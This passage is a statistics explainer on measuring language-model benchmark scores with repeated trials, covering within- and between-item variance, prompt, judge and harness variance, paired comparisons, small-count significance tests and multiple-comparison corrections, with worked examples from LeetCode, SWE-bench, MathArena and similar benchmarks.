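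The pattern is similar in real results. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 5 of the 36 website items in CUA-SWE, so its within-item variance there is about 0.046. Its average of 67.6% has a standard error of 2.1 points as an estimate of benchmark accuracy and 7.3 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy. Unlimited trials on the same items would reduce the 7.3 to 7.0.

### The intraclass correlation

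The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses the balance between the two variances as one number:

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) equals the correlation between two trials of the same randomly chosen item. If every item has the same pass probability, the ICC is 0 and a second trial of the same item is as informative as a trial of a new one. If the model always passes some items and always fails the others, the ICC is 1 and a second trial adds no information. In the ten-item example, the ICC is 0.169 / 0.269, or 0.63.

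Pooling all the trials understates the variance for generalized accuracy by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (R − 1) · ICC

With three trials per item and an ICC of 0.63, the design effect is about 2.3, so the 30 trials contain about as much information about generalized accuracy as single trials of 13 different items.

When pass probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the ICC is 1 / (a + b + 1). This makes it easy to compare the three distributions used earlier as priors for a single item. All three have a mean of 50%, and the table gives standard errors for generalized accuracy on a benchmark of 100 items:

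| Distribution of pass probabilities | ICC | 1 trial per item | 3 trials per item | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 0.2), mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.71 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally common | 0.33 | 5.0 points | 3.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Beta(5, 5), mostly near 0.5 | 0.09 | 5.0 points | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |

The first column of standard errors is constant because, for results scored 1 or 0, the two variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean pass rate. The usual formula √(μ(1 − μ) / N) is therefore correct for a single run, however the total is divided between the two variances. The division matters only when the evaluator adds trials. Miller worked through the case where the questions' pass rates are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that four trials per question halve the variance, while no number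 of trials can remove more than two-thirds of it.

### When there are too few items for a normal interval

For the ten-item example, the normal 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from 25% to 81%, which is probably too narrow. The factor 1.96 assumes a roughly normal estimate with a known standard error, but here the standard error is itself a rough estimate from ten pass rates. Taking the factor from Student's t distribution, a standard correction for small samples, widens the interval to 21% to 86%, though this still assumes roughly normal data.

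In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal interval performed badly with three results and still fell short of its stated confidence with many more. With 100 questions and one answer to each, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

In another experiment, closer to repeated trials, they simulated benchmarks whose questions come in groups of similar difficulty, such as several questions about one passage of text. Three trials of one item also form a group that shares a difficulty. For such data, Miller had recommended clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how strongly results within a group agree. When there was little data, neither the ordinary interval nor the clustered one reached its stated coverage. A Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model did so at every size tested. This method had an advantage because the simulated data came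 from the same model it assumes, but in further tests with other distributions it generally did no worse than the normal interval.

### What five trials of 99 coding problems showed

How much repeated trials help depends on the size of the two variances. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both for 16 models from five providers. They took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, in March 2026. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. LeetCode's judging system ran the programs, and only an "Accepted" verdict counted as a pass. They dropped one problem because five requests to GPT-4.1 returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 trials.

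On average, a model passed all five trials or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. With so few mixed results, there was little within-item variance for further trials to average away. Zhou and colleagues express the limit as a variance ceiling:

1 + within-item variance / between-item variance

This is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score, compared with a single run. A ceiling of 2 would mean that unlimited trials halve the variance. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so it shrinks less. These are the results for three of the models with the detailed prompt:

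| Model | Mean pass rate | Within-item variance | Between-item variance | ICC | Ceiling | Most that intervals can narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 1.71 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 12% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2% |

Zhou and colleagues left two models out of their summary figures because of inconsistent settings. Among the other 14, the median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited trials would narrow the median model's interval by 14%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ceiling and Qwen-Turbo the lowest.

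In the same data, the pooled interval for GPT-4.1, which treats all 495 trials as independent, was 8.6 points wide from end to end. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly redrew whole problems and then trials within them, and got an interval 18.2 points wide for generalized accuracy. The interval for benchmark accuracy was 4.1 points wide. Across the 14 models, pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for generalized accuracy and about twice as wide as they should be for benchmark accuracy. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard could not be separated.

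In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time. Normal intervals with the correct variance contained it 93% to 95% of the time. With about 100 items, the choice of variance formula therefore affected coverage far more than the normal approximation did.

### Weighing new items against new trials

If trials were the only cost, an evaluator who wanted to estimate generalized accuracy would always do best to run each item once and spend the rest of the budget on new items. But someone has to write each new item, check it and make sure that it has not leaked into training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore give each item a cost c_item and each trial a cost c_trial. With a budget B, the evaluator can afford

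N = B / (c_item + R · c_trial)

items. Putting this N into the variance formula gives

(between-item variance + within-item variance / R) · (c_item + R · c_trial) / B

Multiplying out the brackets produces one term that grows with R, between-item variance · c_trial · R, and one that shrinks, within-item variance · c_item / R. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best number of trials:

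R* = √((within-item variance / between-item variance) · (c_item / c_trial))

In the LeetCode data, the ratio of the median within-item variance to the median between-item variance was 0.28. At that ratio, five trials per problem are optimal when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a trial. Because an evaluator can only run a whole number of trials, two trials beat one under the same cost model only when a new problem costs more than about 7 times as much as a trial, and three are best when it costs between about 21 and 43 times as much. Zhou and colleagues put the threshold for repeating trials at about 3.5 times, where R*, the optimal number of trials before rounding, exceeds 1.

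The costs of items and trials vary widely. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and attorneys checked at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. If each trial cost 10 cents and the variance ratio were again 0.28, the formula would give about 105 trials per contract, although the first ten would bring nearly all of the benefit. Luettgau and colleagues note that one attempt at an agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 per trial, the formula would give about two trials, even for an item as expensive as a CUAD contract.

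Missing the optimum usually widens the interval only slightly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that using five trials would widen it by 1.3% if problems cost ten times as much as their five-trial design assumes, and by 9% if they cost a tenth as much.

They conclude that the main reason to repeat trials on their benchmark is to estimate the two variances. A single run is enough to compute a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but not to determine how much of the variation comes from inconsistency. With one trial per item, every observed pass rate is 0 or 1, whether the model is perfectly consistent or has a 50% chance of passing each item. An interval for benchmark accuracy therefore needs at least two trials per item.

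To find out how many trials are enough, Zhou and colleagues estimated each model's ceiling from half of the problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half. The average error was about 0.25 to 0.27 with two trials and 0.18 to 0.25 with three. Even with all five trials it was 0.16, because the two halves contained different problems. These errors are large, since the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1. A pilot with two or three trials can show that repetition would help little, but it cannot reliably rank models by their ceilings.

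The results come from one benchmark, run at a temperature of 0.3 for the models that accept a temperature setting. A higher temperature would probably increase the within-item variance and with it the ceiling, as would a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty for the models tested. The study covers only single answers in Python, so it provides little evidence about agents, which can go wrong at many more points in a long task. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems rather than a random sample, so the wider population that generalized accuracy refers to is somewhat hypothetical. Because the providers processed requests in batches in an unknown order, the researchers could not check whether the providers' systems changed between trials.

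### Why Wang's measurements favour repetition

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Wang measured both variances across many benchmarks using millions of question-level results. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, variation between answers to the same question was typically larger than variation between questions.

The contrast arises mainly because Wang measured the gap between two models' scores on the same questions, while Zhou and colleagues' ceilings describe each model's score alone. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out of the gap, but randomness in their answers does not. Suppose two models both have a pass probability of 0.9 on the same half of the items and 0.1 on the other half. Each model's score has a between-item variance of 0.16 and a within-item variance of 0.09. The gap has a between-item variance of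 zero, because the models have the same pass probability on every item, and a within-item variance of 0.18.

Wang's clearest case is MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half of that due to randomness in a single answer. If it were exactly half, three trials per problem would narrow the interval for the gap between two models by 32%, and unlimited trials would narrow it by 55%. In a SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the standard error due to the choice of problems was only about a sixth of that due to randomness, so three trials would narrow the interval by 41%. Repetition is therefore much more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating one model's generalized accuracy.

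Wang's results also suggest a higher ceiling for single models than the LeetCode data do. Wang found that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the mean pass rate, described the pass probabilities of questions well. The two variances are equal in this distribution, so the ceiling is 2 and intervals can narrow by up to 29%, about twice the LeetCode median. The higher temperatures may explain part of this gap. Wang also fitted the distribution to groups of models with similar scores, so some of the differences between models may have counted as inconsistency.

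Changing the temperature can shift variance between the within-item and between-item parts without changing the total. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, most of the variance came from randomness in the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller had described how this happens in a true-or-false test with uniformly distributed pass probabilities. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pass probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeated trials no longer help. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores less variable.

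Wang also tested variance estimates that don't subtract the contribution of randomness from the between-item variance. With five answers per question on MATH500, these estimates were off by about 70% for the gap between two models, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't average out the error because randomness inflates the estimate on every question.

A variance decomposition in *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 1.2% of the variance in one comparison and 0.6% in another to repeats, but these figures cover only shifts that affect a whole run, such as every item scoring slightly lower on the third run. Variation in individual items from run to run would instead fall into the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the total variance. Similarly, an evaluator who sees nearly identical totals in three runs learns little about how consistent the model is on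 each item.

### Models that fit all items at once

The variance formula treats each language model separately. An evaluator who has tested many of them on the same items can also use all the results together, since an item that 20 models fail is probably hard for the next one as well. Keller and colleagues do this with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Such a model works with the log-odds of a pass, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1. A simple version for a benchmark is

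ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the item

A language model with an ability of 1 has a pass probability of 73% on an item of difficulty 0, 27% on one of difficulty 2 and 5% on one of difficulty 4. The GLMM treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually normal, and estimates the distribution's spread from the data. This spread replaces the between-item variance.

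Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary compares three types of interval on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest uses the standard deviation of the results across questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. For generalized accuracy, this method is valid but gives the widest intervals. Averaging several trials per question narrows them, and the GLMM narrows them further, while the estimated accuracies stay similar. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest method gives intervals that are much too wide because they include variation in question difficulty, which adds no uncertainty when the questions are fixed.

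GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions had especially high difficulty estimates for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels had little relation to these estimates. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple formula above implies that the same items are hard for every language model. If one model is unusually good at chemistry, its results won't fit unless the evaluator adds a term for that model on chemistry items, and estimating that term takes more data. NIST says that GLMMs increase precision when they are well specified, and that they offer some ways to check this.

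HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, also uses linear models on the log-odds scale, but it estimates them with Bayesian methods and adds levels for subdomains and domains. Luettgau and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of averaging each item's trials and comparing the averages with a t-test. Averaging first discards information about consistency. It also gives an item with one trial the same weight as an item with ten, although the second average is much more precise. A multilevel model uses the individual results and accounts for this difference in precision.

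Bayesian estimates also suit decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety policy under which a score above 25% on some test raises concern. A rule based on the score alone would flag 25.1% but not 24.9%. With a posterior distribution, the policy can instead limit the probability that the true value is above 25%.

A multilevel model requires more work from the analyst, who has to specify the levels and the priors, check that the fitting software has reached a stable answer, and compare alternative models. The priors matter most where data are scarce. With 500 items in three domains, for example, the analyst can estimate how much items vary but learns little about how much domains vary, so the prior largely determines how far the result extends to a fourth domain. For a single language model on one set of similar items, the variance formula is simpler and needs fewer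 assumptions. A multilevel model is more worthwhile when trials are unevenly distributed or when items fall into many related groups.

### What repeated trials leave out

Three trials with the same prompt and grader can't show how the score would change with a different prompt or grader. In the LeetCode data, Qwen-Turbo passed 34.7% of trials with the detailed prompt, and because it was so consistent, the 95% interval for its benchmark accuracy was only 33.8% to 35.6%. With the minimal prompt, it passed 31.1% of trials on the same problems. The narrow interval may be correct, but it applies only to the detailed prompt.

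An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions that hold for other reasonable prompts and judges has to add their variance:

variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / R) / N + prompt variance / V + judge variance / J

Here V is the number of prompt wordings and J is the number of judges, which are language models that grade the answers. The prompt variance measures how much the average score changes from one wording to another, and the judge variance measures how much it changes from one judge to another. This version leaves out interactions, such as two judges disagreeing about particular items.

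More items don't reduce the last two terms. Suppose the average score varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator uses one wording and needs no judge. With 100 items and a standard error of 5 points from the items and trials, a 95% interval that ignores wording contains the average over wordings 93% of the time. With 10,000 items, that standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the interval contains the average over wordings only 37% of the time. The larger benchmark still gives a much better estimate of the score for the one wording used.

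Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing had three language models judge 4,676 of these contests, using five wordings of the instructions. When intervals were based on one judge and one wording, their coverage was reasonable with 100 contests but fell to 78% with 2,000. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

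The largest source of variance differs between evaluations. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, three judges assessed 141 responses from four models. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. The share rises to 73% when it includes judges' disagreements over particular responses and their different reactions to the wording of their instructions. Repeated trials of the same judge on the same response accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as the original design.

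On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Messing also compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding more questions first and then, when those ran out, more wordings.

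The 2.7% depends on which wordings count as reasonable. Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not ask the model to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which prompts test the same ability before measuring how much the choice of prompt matters.

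Two other papers support the concern about judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times. Inconsistency in the scores for a single question made up 44.7% of the variance. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the average gap between closely matched responses was only 0.19 to 0.36 points. Averaging over many items or repeating the grading reduces this inconsistency, but not a judge's general tendency to be strict or lenient.

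*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) measured differences between judges more directly by having models from several providers score the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some judges being stricter overall and from disagreements over particular texts. Overall strictness matters little when one model scores all the texts and the scores are used only to rank them, but it matters a great deal when scores are compared with fixed thresholds, such as when an evaluator sorts them into bands.

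Testing an agent also involves choosing a harness, which connects the model to its tools. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 calculates its intervals from repeated trials of the same 89 tasks, so they cover only within-item variance. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models with six harnesses. Under the leaderboard's method, the intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. After Messing added the variance from the choice of tasks and from how well each model suited each harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

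Messing's wider intervals don't suit a company that has already chosen its prompt, harness and judge and will use no others, because variation between the alternatives doesn't affect it. Messing found that for a fixed set of judges and prompts, the corrected intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time, which means they were wider than necessary. The leaderboard's intervals are reasonable for the expected score on those 89 tasks with that harness, but too narrow for a reader who uses the leaderboard to judge which model handles technical work best.

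## Comparing two models on small pass counts

Even the most lopsided result possible with three trials per model, in which model A passes an item every time and model B fails it every time, is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives a p-value of 0.10, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two models had the same pass probability.

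### Fisher's test on a single item

Fisher's method takes the total number of passes as given. Here there are three passes in six trials. If the models are equally good, the three passes are equally likely to fall on any three of the six trials, and there are C(6, 3) = 20 such sets. One set gives all three passes to A and another gives all three to B, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20. The other possible results are much weaker evidence:

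| Pass counts of the two models | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 1, or 2 and 0 | 0.40 |
| Equal, or one pass apart | 1.00 |

Fisher's test is conservative with counts this small. In 1945, George Barnard proposed an alternative that does not fix the total number of passes. It calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed for every pass probability p that the two models might share, then takes the highest value. Equal models split 3 to 0 in either direction with probability 2p³(1 − p)³, which is at most 3.1%, so a 3 to 0 result is just significant. A gap of two or more passes has a worst-case probability of 22% and is clearly not significant. Under this more lenient test, three trials can separate two models on one item only if one model passes every time and the other never does.

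Smaller gaps are common between models with the same pass probability. If both have a pass probability of 0.5, they get the same count with probability 2 · (1/8)² + 2 · (3/8)² = 31%, and different counts the other 69% of the time. A real difference can also be missed or appear reversed. If A's pass probability is 0.5 and B's is 0.8, B gets the higher count 65% of the time, the two tie 25% of the time, and A gets the higher count 10% of the time.

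To tell 50% from 80% reliably, an evaluator needs far more trials. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the difference is real. With a two-sided 5% test, the number of trials for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass probabilities and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 0.5 and 0.8, this gives

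n = (1.96 · 0.675 + 0.84 · 0.640)² / 0.09 ≈ 38.5

or 39 trials of each model. A simpler version of the formula uses the second square root in both places and gives 36. Fisher's test, being more cautious, needs about 45. To tell 50% from 60%, the first formula gives nearly 390.

### Pairing the results item by item

Many weak comparisons can add up to a strong one. In this invented example, two models each attempt the same 40 items three times. The cells show how many items had each combination of pass counts:

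| | B passes 0 | B passes 1 | B passes 2 | B passes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A passes 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A passes 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A passes 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Model A passes 60 of 120 trials (50%) and model B passes 75 (62.5%). The largest gap on any item is two passes, which gives a p-value of 0.40 on Fisher's exact test, so no single item is enough to show a difference between the models.

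One way to compare the averages is to treat them as independent. The standard error is 6.5 points for A's average and 6.8 for B's, so the standard error of the gap is √(6.5² + 6.8²) = 9.4 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −6 to 31 points, which includes zero.

A paired analysis instead subtracts A's pass rate from B's on each of the 40 items and averages the differences. B leads by one pass on nine items and by two on five, A leads by one on four, and they tie on the other 22. The differences have a standard deviation of 27.9 points, so the standard error of their average is 27.9 / √40 = 4.4 points. The interval for B's lead is now about 4 to 21 points.

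The interval is narrower because the items that are hard for A are mostly hard for B too. The variance of the difference on an item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

where the covariance measures how strongly the two models' results rise and fall together. An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. Wang compares this to two students who sit exams in different years. If one scores 50% and the other 60%, the second may simply have had an easier exam, whereas the same gap on a single exam means more. Pairing would not help if the two models were good at unrelated items, and it would widen the interval if each tended to pass what the other failed.

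A permutation test reaches the same conclusion without assuming a normal distribution. If the models were equally good, swapping their counts on any item would make no systematic difference. The evaluator repeatedly swaps counts at random and records the gap in total passes each time. In this example, only 1.2% of all possible swaps produce a gap of 15 passes or more in either direction.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimated that two models passing about half the problems must differ by about 12 points for the gap to be significant, given one answer per problem and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. In a SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, an unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The gap was 1.7 standard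 errors with pairing, and 3.5 when Wang also averaged each problem's results over five successive stages of training.

Readers often have only the published averages, so they cannot pair the two models' results item by item. Across many pairs of models with similar scores, Wang found that the standard error of the gap from one run each is close to √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the mean pass rate and N is the number of items. Two models near 70% on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified therefore need a gap of about 4 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguished. Comparing separate error bars is less sensitive. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about ±7 points for HumanEval, so a gap would have to exceed √2 · 7, or about 10 points.

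*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied pairing to one model under two conditions. The benchmark has language models control simulated robot arms in 14 kinds of task, with 20 fixed scenes per task. The model either chose where to point the camera or received five fixed views. With camera control, Anthropic's Opus 5 rang a bell in 12 scenes instead of 10, picked up a leaning pen in 8 instead of 6, and grasped a bottle in 15 instead of 13. None of these gaps means much alone, but camera control gave the higher count on all 12 tasks where the two conditions differed. By chance, all 12 differences would favor the same condition, whichever it was, in only one of 2,048 experiments. This sign test ignores the size of each gap, so it would also work with data too coarse to average.

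### "Mean ± standard deviation" over three runs

Many evaluations report a score such as "53.9 ± 3.2" from three runs. The second number is usually the sample standard deviation:

s = √(((x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + (x₃ − x̄)²) / 2)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the scores of the three runs and x̄ is their mean. The standard deviation describes how far apart the runs were. Readers often take it for a margin of error, but with three runs the range from x̄ − s to x̄ + s contains the long-run average only 77% of the time. These are the figures for other common choices, assuming roughly normal run scores:

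| Number after the ± | Chance that the range contains the long-run average |
|---|---|
| One standard error, s / √3 | 58% |
| One standard deviation, s | 77% |
| 1.96 standard errors | 81% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 95% |

The last row uses Student's t distribution. Its factor for three runs is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and 4.30 / √3 is about 2.5. The factor is large because three runs estimate the spread poorly. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one, so an evaluator who observes a standard deviation of 3 points can't rule out a true value as low as 1.6 points or as high as 18.

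VABench reports this kind of score for each task. When the task was to hit a block with a hammer, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max scored "3.33 ± 2.89". With 20 scenes, the three runs must have had 0, 1 and 1 successes to give these numbers. The same 2.89 appears dozens of times in the results because the formula gives that value whenever two runs have the same number of successes and the third differs by one episode.

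Opus 5's score for grasping a bottle was "75.00 ± 0.00", or 15 of 20 scenes in every run. The model may have passed the same 15 scenes each time or different ones, so the equal totals don't show that it is stable. If it had a pass probability of 0.75 on every scene, the true standard deviation would be 9.7 points, and three runs would still have equal totals 2.4% of the time. With 12 models and 14 tasks, we should expect a few such coincidences. The rule that the true standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value also gives no useful range here, since any multiple of zero is zero.

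Over all 14 tasks, Qwen3.8-max scored 53.93 ± 3.17, Opus 5 scored 52.86 ± 2.79 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.55 ± 4.31. An interval of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of Qwen's average runs from about 46% to 62%. The other two averages fall well inside it, so Zhang and colleagues decline to rank the three models. GPT-5.6 Sol's larger standard deviation doesn't show that it is less consistent. If the 280 episodes in each run are independent, the true standard deviation is at most 3.0 points, and with a true value of 3.0, three runs would give a standard deviation of 4.31 or more about 12% of the time.

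An evaluator who has the result of every trial can estimate the spread between runs much better than from run totals alone. Wang notes that the variance of a few run totals is right on average but imprecise, because it discards the results of individual items. Averaging the within-item variance over all items uses the same trials and gives a steadier estimate. Both methods leave out variation from the choice of items, which is why Wang warns against relying on curves that plot a benchmark score during training. Two curves can stay clearly apart even though a different set of items would have reversed their order.

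### How well published rankings hold up

In their LeetCode study, which first appeared in June 2026, Zhou and colleagues used a paired version of their bootstrap to compare models and could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs. Each simulated repetition used the same redrawn problems for every model, and they counted how often each model came out ahead. The unresolved pairs include every pair within the top three. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.6 points lower, in only 57% of the repetitions.

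The three neighbouring pairs that could be separated were 6.9, 7.1 and 8.3 points apart, while the widest unresolved gap was 5.5 points. Neighbours are the hardest pairs to separate, and the overall ranking was still far from arbitrary. The top and bottom models were 56 points apart, and the 95% interval for rank covered two to four positions for all but one model.

For MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues calculate rank intervals with a permutation test, but they swap single answers to a problem instead of whole pass counts. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst plausible rank is the number of models minus the number significantly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME problems, the third-highest score of 34 models. No model was significantly better and 27 were significantly worse, so its interval ran from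 1st to 7th. On four competitions combined, with 143 problems in total, its interval narrowed to 1st to 3rd among 15 models.

Because the test swaps single answers, it shows whether two models differ on these problems. For a claim about similar problems, the evaluator should swap all of an item's trials together, as in the 40-item example, so that four answers to one problem don't count as four separate pieces of evidence. Balunovic and colleagues provide another kind of evidence that the ranking carries over, since the rank correlations between models' results on AIME and on two other competitions were above 97%. With a fourth competition, where many scores clustered together, the correlation fell as low as 82%.

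MultiVerse, published in November 2026, also had a stable overall success rate, which differed by less than one percentage point across its three runs. Results varied more within the 240 combinations of model, harness and task type that Yang and colleagues examined, each with about 100 items. In 148 of these combinations, the best and worst runs were at least five points apart.

Independent trials would produce gaps of about this size. Across the experiment, 32.6% of the items had mixed results, which corresponds to a within-item variance of about 0.109. The score on a 100-item run then has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the best and worst of three such runs differ by 5.6 points on average. A five-point difference between two harnesses in a single run is therefore little reason to prefer either.

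Yang and colleagues found that when the same model attempted an item again under the same harness, the outcome changed 21.7% of the time. When they switched between a simple harness and one made for end users, it changed 24.7% of the time. A tester who ran each harness once would see different results on about a quarter of the items and might conclude that the harnesses have different strengths, although nearly as many results would have changed if the tester had run one harness twice.

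### Striking cells in a large grid

Readers tend to look for the most surprising cells in a grid of results, and a large enough grid always has some. Suppose 20 identical models each have a pass probability of 0.5 on each of 40 items, with three trials per cell. On any given item, there is an 86% chance that at least one model passes all three trials and another fails all three. A reader who compares only two of these models still has a 72% chance of seeing them split 3 to 0 on at least one of the 40 items.

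The 3.1% from Barnard's test therefore applies only to an item chosen in advance, and the same is true of any test at the 5% level. If 20 independent comparisons involve no real differences, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Selection also exaggerates real differences. The model with the highest score in a table tends to have been both good and lucky. If 12 models were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the top score would exceed its true value by 1.6 standard errors on average. On a fresh test, that model would probably score closer to the others.

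The simplest remedy is to choose the comparison before seeing the results. If the evaluator wants to test every item, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less, but it requires more trials per item. For 40 items the limit is 0.125%, and Fisher's test needs at least seven trials per model to get a p-value below it, even when one model passes every trial and the other fails every trial.

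Differences in larger cells can remain significant after the correction. MultiVerse has 192 comparisons between the simple harness and an end-user harness, each for a particular model and type of task. If no harness made any difference, about ten of these would still be significant at the 5% level. Yang and colleagues call the grid exploratory and note that its intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

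With 192 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.026%, which corresponds to a gap of 3.65 standard errors. Claude Sonnet 5 passed some trials and failed others on 39.7% of items, so the standard error of the gap between two of its three-run averages is about 3.0 points, and the threshold is about 10.8 points. The OpenClaw harness raised Sonnet's success rate on single-turn tasks by 13.7 points, which is above the threshold. The OpenHands harness raised its success rate on tasks that require asking the user questions by 10.3 points, which is slightly below it. These rough figures account only for variation between trials of the same items.

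The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any false finding. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 5% · k / m. The first k results then count as findings. With 192 comparisons, the cutoff for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.26%. The procedure suits an evaluator who wants leads to follow up and can accept that one in twenty may be false.

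New trials are often the most convincing check. Yang and colleagues report that OpenClaw's advantage for Sonnet appeared in all three runs, at 16, 9 and 16 points. No single run produced the advantage, but the cell stood out because of those same three runs. A fourth run would be independent of that selection. For a single item with three trials per model, the check takes only six more trials. If two identical models split 3 to 0 by chance, three new trials of each would repeat the split in the same direction at most 1.6% of the time.

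## What small counts can show about ability, inability and reliability

People use pass counts to support three different claims about a model and a task. A claim of ability means that the model can do the task at least sometimes, so its pass probability p is above zero. A claim of inability means that p is zero or too small to matter, and a claim of reliability means that p is close to 1. Three trials support these claims very unequally, even when the count is as favourable as possible:

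| Claim | Most favourable count | What the count establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | At least 1 of 3 | p is above zero, if the pass is genuine |
| Inability | 0 of 3 | p is below 63% |
| Reliability | 3 of 3 | p is above 37% |

The percentages are one-sided 95% limits. Even if a model passes all three trials or fails all three, the opposite result may be more common over many trials.

### One success and the chance of guessing

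One pass shows that a model's pass probability is above zero, however many other trials failed. It shows ability only if the model passed by doing the task, and some tasks can be passed by guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that picks at random passes at least one of three trials 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³) and all three 1.6% of the time (0.25³).

The 1.6% figure is for a model that guesses afresh each time. A model that doesn't know the answer may instead favour one option, and if it always picks the same one, it will pass all three trials on about a quarter of the questions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a partial remedy. In tests on biology and chemistry, the evaluators shuffled the answer options and asked each question several times. If the order changes between trials, a model that always picks option B will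 be right about a quarter of the time on each question. Shuffling doesn't help if the model favours an option for its wording rather than its position.

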